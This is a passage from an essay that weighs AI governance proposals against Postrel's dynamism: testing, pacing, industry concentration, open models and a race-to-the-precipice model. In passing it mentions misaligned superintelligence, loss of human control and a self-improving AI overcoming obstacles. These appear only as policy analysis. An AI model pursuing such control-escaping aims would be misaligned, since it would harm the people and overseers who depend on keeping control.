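Mandatory testing shows why one label for a whole policy can mislead. Tests produce feedback, and if several licensed organisations ran them, competition could improve the methods. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent officials from blocking models arbitrarily or secretly, which should make the rules more predictable. But blocking a model overrides what its developer knows and can remove a competitor from the market. A dynamist might reasonably support the tests but oppose the power to block models. Someone who thinks one bad model could be fatal will reply that tests are of little use if nobody can act on the results.

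The waiting period is harder to classify. It restricts every frontier developer, even one with good reason to think its model is safe, and none can opt out. But a fixed delay is simple, applies to all such models alike and does not require officials to decide what anyone should build. In those respects, it is closer than a licence to the general rules Postrel likes. According to Stanton, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future ones. Postrel could accept this as a company's own rule, since she allows firms to bind themselves strictly as long as they have competitors. Her rules count against the delay only when a legislature imposes it on everyone.

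Industry-wide pacing is the most technocratic of Amodei's ideas, because somebody would have to decide how fast the whole field should advance. Others in the industry also support it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others. The list later grew to 1,171 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories build the technology for a living, so "anti-technology" describes them poorly, but their request is not necessarily dynamist.

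The employees asked for the means to slow down, which was less than some of the coverage suggested. The headline of ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented this as a call to actually slow down. The difference may not reassure a dynamist, since Postrel's own example of technocracy, the petrol rationing of 1974, was also a contingency plan that officials drew up.

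The signatories also disagree about what should come next. In comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI says developers must coordinate to slow the race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved. Schulman's suggestion is closer to the example of the fishers of Alanya, who worked out their rota among themselves. It would satisfy Postrel's fifth rule only if companies could also leave the arrangement, but a company that left could restart the race.

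## Whether frontier AI is decentralised enough for dynamism

A voluntary agreement to slow down AI is conceivable only because so few companies would need to sign it. That small number is awkward for dynamists, because Postrel's method depends on many independent experimenters. When a handful of companies do all the frontier development, there are few attempts to compare, and few outsiders can notice a company's mistakes.

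In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), who co-founded the research group fast.ai, named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the American companies behind the most powerful models of the time. The same three lead the field at the end of 2026. Howard estimated that GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million to train, and the money involved has grown enormously since. Amar Bhidé (2025), who studies innovation at Columbia University, mentions a forecast by Nvidia's chief executive that companies would invest $1 trillion within a few years in data centres that use the kind of chip Nvidia makes.

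Followers have done better than one would expect from these sums. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have matched OpenAI and Google with low-end chips and at a fraction of the cost, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the leaders by some months. Catching up is evidently much easier than leading. Competition from followers gives customers a choice of suppliers and keeps the leaders under pressure, both of which Postrel would want. But there are very few leaders, and they are still the first to face whatever problems a more capable model brings.

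### Training a model and using one

Almost anyone can use AI, though, and anyone with suitable hardware can adapt an open-weight model. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 62% of programmers already coded with AI. Much of this happened without any institution deciding on it, as when a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing. This is close to what Postrel admires, since the doctor knows the patient and no central office had to approve the experiment.

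Bhidé's *The Venturesome Economy* (2009) explains why a dynamist might care more about these users than about the companies that train models. Arguing against Americans who feared Chinese and Indian research, Bhidé described innovation as a "massively multiplayer, multilevel, and multiperiod game" in which a breakthrough is worth little until people at lower levels work out what to do with it. A German physicist patented a transistor in 1928, but nobody built it. Bell Labs made a practical one in 1947, but it remained largely a laboratory curiosity. Sony, then a tiny company, paid $50,000 for a licence, and radio manufacturers had to solve their own engineering, pricing and marketing problems. Transistors took about two decades to replace vacuum tubes in radios and televisions.

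Bhidé applied the same reasoning to DeepSeek. He wrote that the willingness and ability of businesses and consumers to use new technology matters most, wherever the research comes from. If he is right, having three companies at the top does not greatly hinder dynamism, as long as the millions of people below them are free to experiment.

Bhidé's account assumes that the lower levels need people. In the DeepSeek article he wrote that, in his experience, chatbots were worse than useless for research and summaries, but newer models have made that judgment out of date. As AI gets better at engineering, design and marketing, fewer of the many players he describes have to be human.

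The users' independence is also doubtful. Howard cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who warn that if only a handful of companies can build the best models, the resulting monoculture may worsen security risks and make outcomes more alike. A million firms that rely on one model may all inherit the same flaw, and they also depend on the model's owner. Bhidé (2021), in *Note on Productive Knowledge*, observes that phone app developers rely on Apple's and Google's app stores. He presents this as a help to small developers, which it is, but it also lets two companies decide which apps most people can get.

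Running many trials also doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from them. Bhidé thinks simple trial and error suits the phone game Angry Birds, where the goal is clear, the player can change very few things and the result is immediate. Someone developing a driverless car has to choose among goals as well as methods, and no test can reliably show how the car will perform over many years. The doctor with the treatment plan may never find out whether the chatbot's advice was good.

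### Whether people would still be deciding

Postrel's first rule lets people act on their own knowledge. Toner argues that human agency is therefore a core part of dynamism, though she acknowledges that Postrel does not write about it directly. She infers it from the book because she is confident that Postrel would not celebrate a world where wealthy corporations created and competed while most people could not take part. By the same reasoning, a busy economy of AI systems would not count as dynamic if humans were dead or powerless. Toner thinks that without this condition, a dynamist would end up wanting as much activity as possible, whoever or whatever carried it out. She uses Bostrom's phrase "a Disneyland with no children" to describe the result.

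The inference seems right, but it changes the argument. Postrel's main reason for leaving decisions to hairdressers and fishers is that they know things officials do not. That reason would weaken if an AI system had more of this knowledge than the hairdressers and fishers do. A dynamist would then have to say that people should make their own decisions about their lives even when an AI system could make better ones.

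Applying Postrel's dynamism to AI risk is hardest to defend where nobody is compelled to use AI. A shopkeeper who lets an AI system set the prices has chosen freely, and Postrel's five rules would protect that choice. If nearly everyone makes similar choices, people may lose the ability to steer events even though nobody has broken a rule. Toner fears this gradual loss of control, but the rules contain no remedy for it.

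Manheim's objection is about externalities, the harms that innovators impose on people who never agreed to them. In Postrel's examples, business freedom and social dynamism mostly go together, since a bad hairdresser loses customers and harms few other people. That may not hold for smarter-than-human AI, and Manheim does not want the people most willing to take risks to decide alone whether to build it.

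### Whether central control would be worse

Howard argues that safety regulation would concentrate power even further. His essay is about the 2023 proposal to license frontier models, not Postrel, but Toner cites him as someone who takes powerful AI seriously and fears centralised power more than misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people that pursues the wrong goals).

Howard argues that because frontier AI models are general-purpose tools, nobody can guarantee that they will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer will never send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service, such as a chatbot, while people inside the company keep the full version. In his view, if AI becomes extremely powerful, the gap between these people and everyone else will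 become enormous, and others will try to close it by theft, bribery or taking over the organisations concerned. Howard also thinks that people could train a model by linking ordinary computers over the internet, so enforcing the restrictions would mean monitoring computers everywhere.

He thinks licensing would entrench the leading companies, because a newcomer would need permission to build anything as good as what they already have. The licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, and the companies would have a strong incentive to capture it. This concern is hard to dismiss, because although a licence for frontier training would spare most developers, the few it affected would include the companies close enough to challenge the leaders.

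Yet Howard's essay also explains why the field would concentrate even without licensing. Companies with full access to good models can use them to build better ones. Google has its own data, chips and data centres, and each new user brings it more data. Not licensing AI would avoid adding to these pressures but would not remove them.

Howard wants the law to regulate the use of AI but not its development, because he sees a model as a mathematical function that harms nobody until somebody uses it. This argument was more plausible for the chatbots of 2023. Developers now run agents during training and testing, sometimes with access to other computers, so a model can cause harm before its release. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That estimate now looks far too low, which makes his advice to wait and learn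 riskier than he supposed.

### Open models and defences

Howard's remedy is to let everyone have the full models. He argues that most people are not criminals, and that experts in computer security or biological weapons could use the same tools as attackers to look for threats. He compares this to open-source software, which runs most of the web, though he admits that it does not solve every problem.

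Toner also values open models, and she describes the friction she wants before frontier ones are released as a narrow exception. A good dynamist reason for this exception is that trial and error handles a mistaken open release badly. The owner of a closed model can correct or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Friction also gives defenders time. Toner recommends developing technologies that help people manage the dangers of other technologies, which some call defensive accelerationism, though she cannot easily fit this under Postrel's five rules. If a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws stays closed for a few months, its owner can let software companies fix their products before attackers have a similar model. This only helps where a fix exists and people install it. It also lets the owner decide who counts as a defender,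 which is the sort of power that worries Howard.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could assist cyberattacks and biological weapons development, but objects that a handful of private companies are beginning to decide who may work at the frontier. The essay opposes unconditional openness and calls for a research commons with the resources to compete. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, similarly reject the choice between a few dominant labs and powerful open models without adequate safety oversight. A well-funded commons would add independent experimenters in model training, where they are scarcest, but somebody would still have to pay for it and decide which researchers to admit.

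### Whether fewer projects would be safer

Toner criticises the assumption in AI safety that fewer leading projects would be better, but there is a formal argument for it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses how much care to take, but care slows it down, and a careless winner may cause a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Extra teams and extra enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

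A simplified version with two teams shows why. Let *s* be the leader's level of care, which is also the chance that its AI turns out safe. Let *d* be the leader's advantage, measured as how much more care it can take than its rival and still tie. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and *v* to the other team, where *v* is low if the teams are enemies. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

The rival can overtake the leader by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*, which is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *vs*. The rival will hold back as long as *vs* is at least *s* − *d*, so the most care the leader can take without losing the race is

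*s* = *d* / (1 − *v*),

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, the lead tends to shrink. If abilities fall at random, and evenly, over a range of 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). The table gives the care that a leader with this average lead could take. The values of *v* are invented.

| Teams | Average lead | Enemies (*v* = 0) | Cool relations (*v* = 0.6) | Friendly relations (*v* = 0.8) |
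|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 33% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 10% | 25% | 50% |

In every column, having fewer teams increases care until it reaches its maximum. But nine friendly teams can take as much care as four on cool terms, so a dynamist who accepts the model can try to reduce enmity instead of the number of teams. In the conclusion that Toner quotes, Armstrong and colleagues recommend doing both.

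Newer research supports parts of this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a race where unsafe development was faster, and found that falling behind led them to develop unsafely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

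However, the models differ on whether it is safer for competitors to know about each other's capabilities. In *Racing to the precipice*, danger rises as teams learn more about each other. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, also cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Neither result alone is enough to justify a policy of secrecy or openness.

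Merging companies may also increase enmity. If each country gathered its developers into one national project, there would be fewer teams, but governments would be racing each other. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* warns that such a race could make conflict between great powers more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. The added enmity could outweigh the benefit of having fewer teams, since two teams with high enmity do worse in the table than four with less.

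The simplified model also counts any safe AI as a success, whatever its owner does with it. With nobody to race against, a single project could take full care. But it would have no competitor to expose its mistakes, and its owner might be able to keep power indefinitely. Toner thinks people who avert disaster by massively concentrating power have not succeeded, because they still have to return to a world that allows decentralised experiment.

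### If AI speeds up its own development

The many players Bhidé describes need time, and the AI Futures Project doubts that they will get it. In a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it predicted that AI would begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through fields such as medicine, because mistakes there can do serious harm and institutions are careful.

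The group answers that the boldest adopters set the pace, and that the most important are AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a prediction tool, but an AI company can use its newest model for research immediately. If that research produces a superintelligence, the company can use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, including bureaucratic ones.

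Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that real-world trials limit the speed of progress. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand road testing only as far as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only show how much data today's AI systems need. An AI system that learned from fewer examples would get through trial and error much faster, but the people who had to check the results and change the rules would not speed up to match.

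The group's figures on doctors and programmers show that AI spreads quickly, but the claim that AI research will accelerate itself remains a forecast. If the acceleration is slow, users and rival developers will have time to find faults and adapt. If it is fast, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and open-weight models that trail by some months would then do little to check the leaders.
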